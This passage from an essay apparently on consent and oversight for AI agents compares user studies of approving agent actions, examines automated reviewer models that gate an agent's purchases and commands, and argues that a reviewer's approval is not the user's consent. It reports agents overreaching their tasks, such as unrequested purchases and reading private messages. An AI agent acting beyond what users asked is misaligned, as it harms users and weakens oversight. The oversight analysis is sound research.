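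People in the two studies also had to notice different things. Yan's participants could recognise overreach just by comparing the action with the tasks they had been given, while a tester had to work out what a command would do to know it was dangerous. Yan's participants were only supervising, more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, and they had just answered questions about unrequested purchases and reading private messages. The testers were trying to get coding work done and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

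A refusal also means something slightly different in the two studies. Approving a dangerous command is nearly always a mistake, but Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the task, even if the participant was happy with it. When every action needed approval, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and some of them may have thought the call was a good idea.

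The comparisons with automated review also differ, because Anthropic measured what its classifier blocked, whereas participants in Yan's study made the final decision. Yan's reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The study's 54% block rate therefore measures people's answers rather than the model's judgement. The reviewer also asked three unnecessary questions, and seven actions are far too few to establish its accuracy.

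These results are compatible. People seem to do reasonably well with a few clear questions about what they want, and badly with technical questions that interrupt other work. An experiment that varied the number of prompts and their wording separately would show how much each contributes.

### Can a model consent for the person who chose it?

If Ana turns on automated review and the reviewer approves a purchase, did she consent to it? The case for saying yes runs as follows:

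1. Ana may leave it to someone or something else to decide whether a particular action goes ahead.
2. By using automated review, she chose to do so.
3. The purchase was one of the decisions she left to the reviewer.
4. The reviewer approved the purchase.
5. Ana therefore consented to it.

The first premise is easy to accept for human deputies. A company director can let a finance manager approve invoices, and the manager's decisions bind the company. A model can't be a deputy in the legal sense, since it can't owe Ana any duties. A weaker form of the premise still holds, because she can make the model's approval a condition of her grant, for example "buy a flight under 900 euros if the reviewer finds nothing wrong".

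The second premise depends on how Ana started using the reviewer. Someone who read about auto mode and switched it on has made a choice, while someone whose software began starting in auto mode after an update, with a one-time notice, has mostly just not objected. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an attorney can pass on authority only if the document expressly allows it. A similar standard for agents would require Ana to turn on automated review herself, at least for payments and messages. She also seldom chooses the reviewing model. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used the same model as both agent and reviewer, which makes both more likely to misread her request in the same way.

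The third premise causes the most trouble in practice. A reviewer can follow limits that Ana has stated, but it can't reliably infer the ones she hasn't. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every action when the instruction came in the user's own message. A reviewer should do that if its job is to carry out her wishes, but it offers little protection when she asks for something unwise. The harder cases are when she said something related, such as "sort out the trip", and the reviewer treats it as permission for a particular payment.

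The fourth premise is a question of fact that a good log can settle. But even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. It follows only that Ana authorised the purchase, because it met the conditions she had set, and not that she agreed to this flight on this date, which she may never have seen. So the reviewer's approval isn't a confirmation, and it can't raise her 900-euro limit either.

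Defenders of automated review can reply that a tired user's click is hardly consent either, and that a reviewer that stops more bad actions serves her better. Given the testers' results, that is a good reason to use automated review for routine coding commands, but not to record the reviewer's decisions as the user's. In a dispute, a log entry reading "approved by user" would suggest that Ana saw the purchase. "Approved by automated review under the user's settings" would be accurate, and would prompt people to ask who chose those settings.

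That affects who should pay when the reviewer is wrong. Kunsman told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", which is a fair standard for an engineer who understands the tool and knows when to leave it, but harsh on a consumer whose provider chose the reviewer and made it the default. If the reviewer lets through a purchase above Ana's stated limit, the provider has the stronger duty to cover the loss. If the purchase fits everything she stated and she forgot to mention the dates, more of the loss should fall on her.
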